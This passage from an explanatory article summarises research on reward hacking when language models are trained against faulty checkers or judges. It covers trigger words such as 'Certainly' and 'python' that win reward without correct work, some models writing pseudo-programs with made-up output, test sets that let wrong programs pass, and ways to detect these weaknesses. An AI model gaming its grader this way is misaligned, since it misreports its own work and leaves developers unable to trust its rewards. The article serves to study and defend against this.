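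False positives did more damage because a model can earn the reward without doing the arithmetic. When the checker accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate reached almost 100% by about step 50 of 500. Nearly every response then earned the same reward, so the model could no longer learn from it.

The two trigger words had different effects because of what came with them. Models that learned to say "Certainly" mostly just put the word in front of a normal calculation. Models that learned to say "python" wrote something resembling a program and then made up its output. To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues use the "conditional advantage" of a trigger t:

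C(t) = average of A* over the responses that contain t

A* is how far a response's true reward lies above the average for its question, divided by the standard deviation. If one of four responses to a question is right, it has an A* of about 1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. If the trigger appears in the right response and one wrong one, C is 0.58, so rewarding the trigger also rewards the right response. If it appears only in two wrong ones, C is −0.58, and rewarding the trigger pushes the model away from right answers.

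They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases led to collapse when C was negative and to a stall when C was positive. Rare phrases with a negative C tended to disappear before they did harm.

The checker's error rate before training didn't predict these outcomes. In one experiment, the checker accepted approximate answers on only one side of the correct value, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but training went worse than when it accepted both, probably because the reward consistently pushed the model in one direction.

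Given these findings, using targeted items to correct a rare false positive may matter much more than its share of a test set suggests, since a model in training can make the rare case common. But a faulty template for those items can also create a systematic error. If hundreds of items taught a judge to accept any interval with the right numbers, a model could learn to ignore whether the endpoints are included without being marked down. Random labelling mistakes across the same number of items would be much harder to exploit.

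Real grading errors may do less harm than invented ones. Zhang trained small models on 250 programming tasks, with rewards from either a standard set of about three tests per task or a separate set of about 105. Certain wrong programs consistently passed the smaller set. This raised the models' rewards by 8.37 points, but in the main experiment, models trained with the smaller set scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out tasks than those trained with the larger one. With 95% confidence, the true difference was below 0.75 points.

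The likely reason is that no single trick worked across tasks. The untrained models were already writing the same kinds of wrong programs, and training didn't make these programs more common overall. In the largest group that Zhang examined, all 55 programs were different. The models had one to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps, so larger models or models trained for longer could still find something to exploit. A language-model judge may also be easier to exploit than a fixed set of tests, because wording can influence it.

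Developers can look for grading errors before training starts. Zhang took 16 responses per task from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the small test set failed the large one. Tasks with more such failures also tended to give more undeserved rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Developers could do the same for a judge by regrading a sample of the responses it accepts. This would show where its false positives are, but not whether a model could learn to produce more of them.

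Further checks during training are therefore worthwhile. If the judge's reward keeps rising while accuracy on independently graded responses stays flat, the model has probably found a weakness in the judge. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker for one step in ten was mostly enough to prevent a stall, but preventing a collapse took one step in two. Even then, the model often kept its trigger phrase and learned to combine it with right answers.
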